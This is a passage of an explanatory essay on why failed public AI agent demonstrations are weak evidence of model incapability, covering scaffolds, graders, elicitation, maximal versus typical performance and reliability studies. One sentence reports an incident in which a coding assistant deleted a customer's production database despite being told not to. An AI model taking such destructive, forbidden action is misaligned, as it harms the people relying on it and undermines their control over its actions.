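# What Failed AI Agent Demonstrations Reveal About Capability

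## What a failed agent demonstration consists of

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can carry out many steps, such as browsing websites, writing and running programs, sending messages and managing an account. Since early 2025, AI companies, universities, non-profits and independent groups have run agents in public and published the results. Many of these trials went badly. In February 2025, Anthropic broadcast its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the video game Pokémon Red, and the agent was stuck in one level for nearly 80 hours, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recount in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Other agents have run shops at a loss. People often cite such failures as evidence of what AI cannot do. The strength of that evidence depends on what caused the failure, and the model is only one possible cause.

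### One booking, step by step

Suppose the secretary of a choir asks an agent to book a rehearsal room at a community centre for Thursday evening.

An agent's language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a web page itself. Software around the model, which researchers call the scaffold or the harness, opens the page. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model.

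The scaffold sends the model the secretary's request and a list of tools, which are actions the model may call for: here, opening a page, clicking and typing. The model writes a command to open the centre's website. The scaffold checks that the action is allowed, carries it out, turns the resulting page into text and sends that back with the history so far. The model then proposes the next action. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's part of this loop into six jobs: converting raw feedback into something the model can read, selecting what goes into the model's next input, deciding when to retry or stop, executing actions, keeping a memory, and enforcing permissions and budgets. A fault in any of these can make a run, which is one complete attempt at a task, fail.

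Two limits apply throughout the run. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in during one call. On a long task the history outgrows this window, so the scaffold has to cut or summarise the history. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a scaffold with a compacting step that trims the assembled material before it reaches the model. The token budget caps the total text the model may read and write during the run, all of which costs money.

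The agent finds the room, picks Thursday at seven, fills in the choir's name and presses "submit". A CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs) then appears. This scaffold passes pages to the model as plain text, so the model receives no trace of the puzzle. The agent presses "submit" again, reloads the page, refills the form, and keeps going until the budget runs out. A grader, the check that decides whether a run succeeded, searches the centre's records for a booking, finds none, and marks the run as failed.

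The secretary now knows that this agent did not book this room, but not whether the model can book rooms. A CAPTCHA has little to do with the ability under test, and the agent might have got past it with a scaffold that passed on screenshots, or with a person who solved the puzzle and handed back control. A model might also see the puzzle and decline to solve it on policy grounds, which is different from being unable to. Still, it would be wrong to credit the agent with a booking it never made. It might have failed at a later step, such as a payment page, and the run holds no evidence either way because it ended at the CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues note that the frequency of CAPTCHAs has affected agents' scores on tests of web use.

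Changing the scaffold or helping with the puzzle would be a small case of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers prompt the model to plan, give it tools, generate several answers and keep the best, build it a better scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but has not yet shown. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it achieves with better elicitation.

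### A result about a system, read as a fact about a model

Every report of failure describes how a model performed on one occasion, with a particular scaffold, budget, environment, and grader. Readers tend to remember only the model's name.

The grader is the easiest part to overlook. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's rules. The model found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked this as a failure. The same guide describes tasks built by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grading required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at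 a task, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model. That is a developer's advice about tests meant to be solvable, and it does not apply to problems that nobody has shown to be solvable.

The effect of the scaffold is harder to separate out because there is no neutral scaffold to compare against. Zhang and colleagues ran four general-purpose scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks, for a total of more than 52,000 runs, and the ranking of the scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark. They also recorded separately whether a run solved its task and whether it ended normally with a result the grader could read. An agent may book the wrong room and still end normally, or crash just after booking the right one.

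Published research rarely gives readers enough information to clear up the confusion. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. Among the papers with readable full text that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether it had any. An estimated 52.5% of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class. Most of these papers put questions to a model rather than testing an agent, but a paper that tests an agent has more settings to leave out.

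### Four kinds of public report

What a reader can recover about the conditions depends a good deal on the kind of report.

In a staged experiment, researchers choose a task, set up an agent and record what it does. Kapoor and colleagues call the experiment an open-world evaluation if the task is long and messy, takes place in a real setting, and is run only once or a few times. They judge the result by reading the agent's logs closely. In their first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. They report the model, scaffold and cost, and list the agent's errors, one of which needed a person to step in. Such detail makes a failure easy to diagnose, but the experiment is still a sample of one, and they warn that chance variation between runs may exceed the difference between two agents.

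A livestream shows the hours of aimless wandering that a write-up would compress into a sentence. The Pokémon broadcast used minimal scaffolding, which affects how well the 80 hours measure the model.

Benchmarks are sets of tasks, usually graded automatically, that yield an average score. They allow repetition and comparison, but nobody looks closely at a given failure. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, asked applicants for benchmark funding to build tests on which low scores would correspond to poor performance in the real world. Low scores caused by an overlooked CAPTCHA or a faulty grader do not meet that requirement.

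The last kind is the news story about an accident during actual use. It reports the damage but often omits details such as the model version, the software it ran in and the number of uneventful runs before the accident. Anthropic's guide describes a similar weakness in user feedback, which is sparse, leans towards severe problems and seldom explains the cause. Such a story does show that the accident can happen to an ordinary customer, which may matter more than the missing details to someone deciding whether to rely on the product.

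### Which results reach the public

If agents made two hundred bookings at a community centre last month and one of them left a choir standing in the rain, people will hear about that booking rather than the other 199.

Successes are also selectively reported, because developers and enthusiasts publish runs they are proud of. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced that an agent had rebuilt 94% of the web framework Next.js for $1,100. Kapoor and colleagues report that later analyses found persistent security weaknesses and questioned how far the result would carry over to other software. Readers probably see too many embarrassing failures and impressive successes, and too few ordinary runs, so counting reports can't give a failure rate.

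Researchers who reach negative conclusions may have tested weaker models. Gringras and Salahshoor specified a test of this before running their analysis. They measured how far each paper's best model was behind the strongest one available at the time, using an index of general capability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The gap was an estimated 0.29 points smaller for negative papers than for positive ones, with a confidence interval that includes zero. This is evidence against the suspicion for published papers, but the test doesn't cover unpublished results.

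### How old the model is by the time anyone reads about it

Another distortion is that many evaluations are published long after the models they test were released. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) calculated the age of the newest model in each of 1,845 published evaluations of language models. The median age at publication was 474 days overall. It was 246 days for 2023, 557 for 2025, and 531 for 2026 up to late November. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release.

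Much of the delay occurs before peer review. For journal articles with a known submission date, the median model was already 299 days old at submission, and the journal process added a median of 137 days. The delay was shorter for preprints, which authors post without waiting for review, at a median of 218 days.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf et al., 2026) found that the average lag between a model's release and the study's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. The lag would have reached nearly 33 months if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families instead of moving to newer models.

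Age in days is a crude measure, since a cheap model can be weak on the day of its release. On the Epoch index, Gringras and Salahshoor put the median paper 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of testing, which is roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most papers do not give the date of testing, so the two researchers usually had to assume that it was 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that state a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the existence of a gap is much more certain than its size. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was still the most common main subject of papers in the first quarter of 2026.

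Agent demonstrations usually reach the public faster than journal articles, but they also go out of date. In June 2025, Anthropic and the firm Andon Labs reported on Project Vend, in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and did it badly. That model came out in February 2025, according to the *CORE-Agent* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agent test results. The same page dates Claude Sonnet 4 to May, so the report was already one model behind when it appeared. A reader in December 2026 is reading about a model released 22 months earlier.

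None of this proves that a newer model would have succeeded. Gabashvili states that a successor would not necessarily do better on the same task, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments.

### The question a failure raises

A newer model's success would leave it open whether the older one could have done the job. The narrower question is this: given a reported failure, how likely is it that the same model would succeed at the same task under better conditions, and at what cost? Write $M$ for the model, $C$ for the conditions in which it failed (scaffold, budget, environment, grader, human help) and $C'$ for better ones. The quantity of interest is then

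$$P(M \text{ succeeds under } C' \mid M \text{ failed under } C), \qquad \text{where } C' \text{ costs at most } c.$$

The answer depends on $c$, which includes more than token costs. The run in the App Store experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had approved it. Setting up the agent beforehand cost another $50 and took eight hours of people's time.

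Better conditions also can't include doing the agent's task for it. A person can solve the CAPTCHA, since the agent still has to book the room, but a person who fills in the form has done the agent's job. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about scaffolds, which can raise a score by contributing part of the solution. The question concerns maximal performance, the best a system does when conditions favour it. The secretary, who wants a room on Thursday, may care more about typical performance, what the system does on ordinary occasions.

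An agent's benchmark score can depend heavily on its scaffold and on the grading, as happened with CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the findings of published scientific papers. In November 2025 the leaderboard's team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the hard version with two scaffolds. The page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists scores of 42.22% for $168.99 and 33.33% for $127.41. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then tried the model in Claude Code, the company's own scaffold. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists a score of 77.78% for $87.16, about half the price of the better earlier run. Anthropic gives the final score as 95%, which also reflects corrections to the grading. Sayash Kapoor, one of the leaderboard's developers, announced the reversal in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* on 3 December 2025, a week after the team had released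 the low score.

The model also affected the score. Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier model, scored 42.22% in Claude Code, the same as Opus 4.5 in the weaker scaffold. Nobody could tell from the score alone which model had room to improve.

In other studies, changing the scaffold did not improve results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared specialised scaffolds from Anthropic and OpenAI with METR's own simpler defaults. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Neither specialised scaffold did better, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a stronger negative result on 58 chains of coding requests. It tested four models in a basic scaffold and three alternatives. No alternative raised any model's success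 rate, and in five of the twelve comparisons the rate clearly fell. When a model failed a chain in both the basic scaffold and an alternative, it first went wrong at the same request in 139 of 264 cases. This is roughly what one would expect if many of those failures came from the model or the task.

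## Maximal and typical performance

Psychologists who study work found a difference between maximal and typical performance decades ago, and their measurements suggest that people's best performance is a rather poor guide to how they ordinarily perform.

### From hiring tests to supermarket checkouts

In 1949 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the tests that employers give job applicants into tests of maximum performance and tests of typical performance. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, trace later research to this division. An employer who sets a reasoning test wants to see applicants' maximum performance, and encourages them to score as highly as they can. Typical performance is what a person does from day to day. Cronbach's example was courtesy, which a suitable employee shows in her daily work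 even when she is not "on her best behaviour".

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to job performance in their 1988 study of supermarket cashiers. To measure typical performance, they recorded the average number of items each cashier scanned per shift and the number of entries the cashier had to void, without the cashiers' knowledge. To measure maximal performance, they tested the cashiers' speed and accuracy in several timed sessions that the cashiers knew were observed. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, report that the two measures correlated only slightly, so a manager would have learned little from the timed sessions about who was quick on a normal shift.

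Cascio and Aguinis argue that hiring tests capture something near applicants' maximum performance, because the tests are short and applicants know they are being assessed. Supervisors' later ratings cover long stretches of ordinary work. This mismatch may partly explain why psychologists find it hard to build selection procedures that account for more than a quarter of the variation in job performance.

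*The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (Beus and Whitman, 2012) pooled the available studies and estimated a correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximal performance, which means that each accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. The correlation varied with task complexity, the kind of performance measure and the study's setting. Ability was more strongly related to maximal than to typical performance.

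Some of the gap may come from how researchers measured it. Klehe and Latham quote Sackett's 2007 warning that a fair comparison needs the same kind of measurement, at the same level of detail and the same point in time, and that field studies generally do not meet these conditions. Some studies, for instance, compared an assessment-centre exercise with months of ordinary work, so the task differed as well as the effort.

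A laboratory experiment avoids most of this. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, had 138 people look up prices on the websites of two hardware retailers for an hour and a half. The participants worked alone, on a computer with games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes and left. Participants spent 82% of the watched period on the task, compared with 70% of the time before it and 59% after. They entered 0.87 correct prices per minute while watched, compared with 0.65 before and 0.70 after. Speed under observation correlated 0.65 with speed before it and 0.49 with speed after it. Both figures are higher than the pooled correlation, as one would expect when the task stays the same.

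The extra speed came from effort, since the participants' search methods were, if anything, slightly less efficient while the experimenter was in the room. Their scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated 0.50 with their speed while they were watched, and 0.33 and 0.25 with their speed when they were not. The main reason to measure people at their maximum is that when everyone is trying hard, more of the difference between them comes from ability.

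### Whether the conditions carry over to agents

Sackett and colleagues gave three conditions for maximal performance. People must know that someone is assessing them and accept an instruction to try as hard as they can, and the period must be short enough for them to keep up the effort. Each condition works by raising motivation, and each is hard to apply to an AI agent.

A cashier under observation has a reason to hurry that a language model lacks, since the model has no job to lose. The model may behave differently when its input resembles a test, but not necessarily better. Telling an agent that it is being assessed therefore does not ensure its best performance.

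A tester can write "do your best" into the prompt, but the instruction may not have the intended effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task and found that the tokens and computing used varied widely from one run to the next, especially on open-ended tasks. Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions when a task was hard. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also altered many models' success rates. So the same request can produce unequal effort, and agents sometimes stop with most of their budget unused.

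A short test, the third condition, helps bring out a person's maximum performance but can hide an agent's on a long task, because extra tokens and repeated attempts often produce successes that a brief run would miss. Klehe and Anderson's participants flagged as the work went on, and eight others walked out because it was too tiring or too dull. A model does not get bored, although a long run has other problems, such as a history that outgrows the context window.

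### A maximum at a stated price

Testing an agent differs more fundamentally from testing a cashier in how much the tester controls. In the timed session, the researcher can only ask the cashier to use the hands and stamina she already has. An agent's tester decides its budget, its tools and how many copies of it run at once, so its maximal performance depends partly on those choices.

Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment of nearly that kind. In January 2026 Wilson Lin, of the software company Cursor, ran hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents for a week to build a web browser from scratch. The agents wrote over a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for release. In another experiment, which cost roughly $20,000, Nicholas Carlini had Claude build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It would be odd to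 call either result "the model's maximum" without stating what it cost.

An agent's maximum therefore needs two labels, a cost limit $c$ and a set $H$ of permitted kinds of help. Writing $M$ for the model and $C'$ for a set of conditions, as before,

$$P_{\max}(c,H)=\max_{C'}\,P(M \text{ succeeds under } C'),$$

where $C'$ costs at most $c$ and includes no help outside $H$. No tester can try every prompt and scaffold that money would buy. Leaving aside chance and faulty grading, the best result so far is a lower bound on this quantity. How far below it lies is the elicitation gap that remains.

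Deciding what belongs in $H$ takes judgement. Besides CAPTCHAs, Kapoor and colleagues would let people handle policy refusals and infrastructure failures, and they ask evaluators to state what kind of human intervention they allow and how much. Their own App Store agent shows why this is needed. It lost track of where the correct credentials were, and one could fairly argue that keeping track of them is part of the job.

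Typical performance depends on conditions too, namely the ones that ordinary users happen to set up. If $w(C)$ is the share of real use that takes place under conditions $C$, then

$$P_{\text{typ}}=\sum_C w(C)\,P(M \text{ succeeds under } C).$$

These shares can change quickly. When a company ships a better scaffold to all its customers, typical performance rises even though the model hasn't changed. Kapoor and colleagues argue for measuring upper bounds because something that works today only with generous funding and an attentive engineer may soon be widespread, and institutions need time to prepare. Klehe and Anderson's participants, by contrast, went back to their old pace once the experimenter had left.

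An ordinary benchmark score is not a good measure of either maximal or typical performance. The tester reports an average from one scaffold, which may be far from the best available and unlike anything customers use. The score can help compare models, but readers should be cautious about treating it as a ceiling or a forecast of everyday results.

### Competence and capability

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations, where distraction or limited memory may interfere. For example, someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar.

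The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this to comparisons between humans and machines in a 2020 paper. If a person and a program face different constraints, a difference in their behaviour need not reflect a difference in what they know. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by Millière and Rathkopf, describes two opposite mistakes. One is to assume that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence, when an incidental demand of the task may have caused it. The other is to dismiss a model's success because the model used a strategy unlike a human's.

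Maximal performance is the best behaviour shown on some occasion, whereas competence is a state that researchers infer from behaviour. Even the best performance can understate or overstate competence. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a written intelligence test to a dog. The dog would score nothing however much it was encouraged, partly because it cannot read. An agent's success can overstate its competence if the answer was in its training data or if the scaffold supplied much of the solution.

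Burden's remedy is to report capabilities instead of scores. If a system has to find its way through a set of mazes, a performance-oriented evaluation gives the percentage it solves, while a capability-oriented one might give the largest maze it solves reliably. If the tester adds fifty easy mazes, the percentage goes up but the largest size should stay the same. The largest size also helps more in predicting how the system will do on untested mazes, and Burden regards prediction as the main purpose of evaluation. A capability result is harder to produce because the tester has to know what makes a task difficult, which is fairly clear for mazes but not for running a shop or writing a research paper.

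The philosophers Harding and Sharadin instead propose a conditional analysis. In Burden's summary, a model has the capability to do something if it succeeds when its output is best described as directed at doing that thing. On this analysis, a model's refusal to solve a CAPTCHA is no evidence that it lacks the capability, because its output was not directed at solving the puzzle. The choir's agent is a harder case. It repeatedly directed its output at booking a room, and it failed because the scaffold could not pass on an image. In this short form, the condition accounts for effort but doesn't specify which tools and surroundings count, so the analysis still needs something like $c$ and $H$.

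Engineers tend to avoid the question of inner states. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items with similar conditions. On this view, one failed item isn't enough for a diagnosis, since ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer might explain it. The definition is modest and practical, but it excludes latent capabilities, which have never shown up as a pattern.

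Evaluators must also decide how stable the pattern has to be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability $p$ that a model solves them within a given computing budget. Below a tiny threshold $\epsilon$, success is practically impossible. Above a higher threshold $\delta$, set to exclude "lucky guesses", the model can reliably solve the task. The model solves tasks between the two thresholds only some of the time. Many public demonstrations probably belong in this middle range, where whether a model can do a task depends on how many tries it gets.

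### One success in five and five in five

Take an agent that books a room successfully in 60% of runs, and assume that the runs are independent. In five runs, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.6)^5 = 1-0.4^5 \approx 0.99,$$

and the chance of five successes is

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08.$$

Researchers write the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds as pass@5, and the chance that all five succeed as pass^5. Both describe the same agent, as does its average success rate of 60%. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is widest for agents with middling success rates and narrows only when a single run almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

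| Success rate of one run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 95% |

Someone assessing whether a model could help an attacker break into a computer system needs the at-least-one figure, because the attacker can discard the failures and use the success. Assuming five attempts is also wrong, since the attacker will make as many as the budget allows. At a success rate of 1% per run, 299 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success. The at-least-one figure is appropriate only where failures have little consequence for the attacker and the attacker can recognise a success. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm and closes the way in, the success rate for a single run is a better estimate.

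The secretary needs the other figure, because an agent with a 60% success rate will make all five rehearsal bookings only about 8% of the time. If the secretary can see at once that a booking has failed, however, they can tell the agent to try again, and each booking will take fewer than two attempts on average. Programmers can often do the same, since they can test code before using it. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person who approves the output from agents whose output takes effect directly. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

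Safety assessors also don't always want the at-least-one figure. Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which the coding assistant of Replit, a software company, deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to. An assessor worried about such accidents needs to know how likely an agent is to behave properly every time, which is closer to the secretary's question than to the attacker's.

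Sackett later specified that maximal performance is the level a person can produce on demand, which rules out luck. A basketball player who makes seven free throws in ten when concentrating, and one day makes ten in a row, does not have a maximum of ten. By this standard, the 60% agent can more or less book rooms. An agent that succeeds once in 299 runs cannot do so on demand, although one success may be enough for the attacker.

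The calculation assumes that runs are independent, and averages over many tasks can hide how badly that assumption fails. Suppose two agents each score 60% on a benchmark. The first always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, while the second has a 60% chance on every task. With five runs per task, the first agent solves 60% of tasks at least once and the same 60% every time. The second solves about 99% at least once and about 8% every time. Paying for more runs is therefore worthwhile only with the second agent, but one run per task isn't enough to distinguish the two.

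### Reliability beside accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues built a measure that does tell them apart. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which an agent solves task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_t \hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t).$$

The score is 1 if the agent either always or never solves each task, and 0 if it solves every task exactly half the time. Calculated from true success rates, the score is 1 for the first of the two imaginary agents and 0.04 for the second. Five runs give only a rough estimate of each rate, and the error tends to raise the score, so the second agent would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04. Low scores are therefore, if anything, slightly too high.

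The measure is one of twelve in their study, which borrows its idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well its success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The overall score is the average of these three. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

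Their 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from early 2024 to mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Besides the five ordinary runs per task, they tried five rewordings of each instruction and made tools fail with 20% probability.

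Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to reach a solution.

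Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success much better than earlier models' did. On τ-bench, they also got better at telling which of their own attempts had succeeded, but on GAIA they generally didn't, and some of the newest got worse. Recent models also broke the customer-service rules much less often, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

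The headline comparison needs careful interpretation. Whether an agent gets the same result each time, which is probably what most buyers have in mind, makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Similar steps and steady costs count for as much, though a buyer may not care about the order in which an agent opened its web pages. Most models were already close to the top of the scale for coping with broken tools and changed formats, so those components had little room to rise as models improved. Still, the finding of low outcome consistency does not depend on the index's weighting.

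The reliability measured in the study may also depend on elicitation. Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and they note that other scaffolds could produce quite different reliability profiles. A scaffold that checked each booking before reporting success might help an agent succeed reliably at some tasks it now completes only occasionally, without any change to the model.

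## Scaffolds, tools and what the agent can see

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, describes the agent's loop in a way that helps to separate the scaffold's failures from the model's. A scaffold $h$ has three procedures: $C_h$ prepares the model's input, $U_h$ carries out its actions and $T_h$ decides when to stop. Let $s_t$ be the state of the run at step $t$, including the history, the files and the remaining budget. Until $T_h$ ends the run, each step is

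$$c_t=C_h(s_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_m(\cdot\mid c_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=U_h(s_t,a_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the input, $a_t$ is the action and $\pi_m$ is the model. Only the middle part belongs to the model. If $C_h$ leaves out something important, the model may choose sensibly and still be wrong. If $U_h$ has no way to carry out the right action, a good choice comes to nothing.

### Tools, memory and summaries

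A scaffold limits an agent most directly when it lacks a tool the task needs. If the community centre publishes its prices as a scanned document that the scaffold can't open, the choir's agent can't compare rooms, however well the model reasons. A badly built tool can hurt performance nearly as much. When METR (2024) adapted an open-source scaffold to its own test system, the agent performed very poorly until METR gave it command tools that shortened long outputs and stopped commands that hung.

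Too many tools can also hurt, at least with small models. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a strong model to rewrite the scaffolds of weaker ones. For a task that involved finding anomalies in sensor data, the rewrite cut more than 40 tools to seven, added a simpler tool for database queries, and explained how the database named its tables. One small model's success rate rose from 5.0% to 99.4%.

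Memory failures are harder to spot. Suppose the centre's website shows a cancellation code once, when the booking goes through. Forty pages later the choir changes its plans, but the scaffold has already dropped the page with the code to make room for newer ones. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested this kind of loss in 200 short episodes. In each, the agent had to pick out a fact from earlier in the run from ten options. With the full history, a small OpenAI model was right every time. When the scaffold kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, the success rate fell to 7.5%, close to chance. In a version where the agent could look the fact up again, it did so, and success stayed at 100%.

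A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast, except that it gave no answer where the OpenAI model guessed. Someone reading the logs could mistake the guesses for bad reasoning and the missing answers for refusals, although both models had lost the same fact.

Scaffolds can replace old material with a summary instead of deleting it, but this helps only if the summary includes the details needed later. In an exploratory test by Lencevicius, the model wrote the summaries and could also keep notes. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when it had worked out a fact it needed from clues, but in only 43% when the fact had appeared on the screen. The summaries or notes still contained the fact in 92% and 38.5% of those episodes, respectively, so nearly all the failures occurred because the model had left it out. The scaffold also contributed to these failures because it required a summary before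 it was clear which details would matter.

### One benchmark with two sets of scores

Lost memory had a large effect on results in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many levels the agent clears and how many actions it needs compared with people. The organiser, ARC Prize, chose a plain scaffold to compare different companies' models on equal terms. With this scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games.

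OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to two features of the scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead of deleting it, which raised the score to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth.

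OpenAI has an interest in that result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the plain scaffold, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. These are the best scores across several settings for how much the model reasons. At the "low" setting, the gap was much wider, at 17.5% versus 98.0%.

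ARC Prize stands by the lower scores. Its plain scaffold supplies all the information needed to solve the games and lets the model decide what to write in its notes, and ARC Prize believes a truly general system should manage with that. It now publishes both scores. The plain-scaffold score measures a model's note-taking as well as its play. Note-taking is reasonable to test, but a low score is a poor basis for concluding that the model can't solve the puzzles.

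Lencevicius tried to separate the causes, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The plain scaffold averaged 9 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised the average to 63. Removing one sentence that invited the model to keep notes then lowered it to 36, and sending back the model's earlier reasoning, still without that sentence, raised it to 72. The size of each change is very uncertain because there was one counted run per game and scaffold, Lencevicius chose games where the gap was already known to be large, and two runs of the plain scaffold on the same game scored 58 and 18.

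### Screens, pictures and mazes

Scaffolds for computer use often give the model a screenshot and require it to answer with the position of a click, so the model may pick the right button and still miss it. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) cites earlier work on models that find items on a screen. Models with over 85% accuracy on standard tests lost between 27 and 56 percentage points when the instructions called for spatial reasoning, and further training made them worse. A scaffold can avoid this weakness in the models by listing the buttons by name.

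The study uses mazes seen from above. The agent has to reach a goal, and it may need a key to open a door or a switch to open a gate. Nobody tells it how these work. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each tried 50 mazes, and together they solved 6 of 150. In an earlier trial, the same three models had solved 27 of 45.

The 4% and 60% results come from different mazes. The 27 solves (60%) came from 15 mazes that the researchers had set aside for choosing their protocol, with a written description of the current state beside each picture. The 6 solves (4%) came from the 50 other mazes, with pictures only, a shorter prompt and extended thinking switched on. The fair comparison is within the 15 mazes, where removing only the written description cut the solves from 27 to 5 out of 45, or from 60% to 11%. The data can't show how much of the further drop to 4% came from the new mazes and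 how much from the other settings. Extended thinking is an unlikely cause, since it raised the baseline from 27 solves to 30, so the 50 mazes were probably harder.

The form of the controls also mattered. When the researchers replaced "turn left" and "turn right" with compass directions, the number of successful solves on the trial mazes fell from 27 to 12.

The researchers chose to use pictures alone, knowing that this gave the lowest score, because they wanted to test whether a model could compare two images and work out what its last action had changed. They warn that the near-zero scores apply to that condition and aren't a general estimate of the models' capability.

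One failure in the mazes looks more like a real limit. In 105 episodes, none of the three models solved a maze with a switch and a gate, even though in 38 of them the agent stood on a working switch and could have opened the gate with one action. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18 mazes in 100 episodes, but none of the 70 with a switch. Both treated the switch like something familiar, for example by trying to pick it up.

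The scaffold may still have contributed. Each request gave the model a list of past events and the last three frames, but none of its earlier reasoning. Of the 2,599 prompts that Opus 5.5 received, 472 were identical to the one before and so gave it no new information. Astra had also scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves its rules just as unexplained, when it received the games as text and kept its memory. But mazes and puzzle games differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one unfamiliar mechanism. They plan a text-only version of the mazes, which would help show whether the models fail to see what a switch does or fail to reason about it.

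### Three scaffolds and five models

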